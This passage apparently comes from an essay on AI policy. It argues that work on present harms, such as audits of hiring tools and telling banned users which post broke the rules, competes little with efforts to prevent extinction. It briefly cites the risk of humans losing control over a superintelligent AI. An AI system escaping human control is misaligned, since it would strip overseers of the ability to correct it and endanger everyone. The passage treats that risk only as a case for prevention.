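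Such conflicts arise only where the same people or money could serve either purpose. New York's inspectors cannot prevent the loss of control over a superintelligent AI, so the risk of extinction gives the city no reason to stop checking hiring tools. Foundations, legislatures and young researchers do face the choice. A chance of extinction anywhere near Hubinger's estimate would justify their putting much more into preventing it than they do now. Cheap remedies for present harms, such as telling a banned user which post broke the rules, would take almost nothing away from that work.
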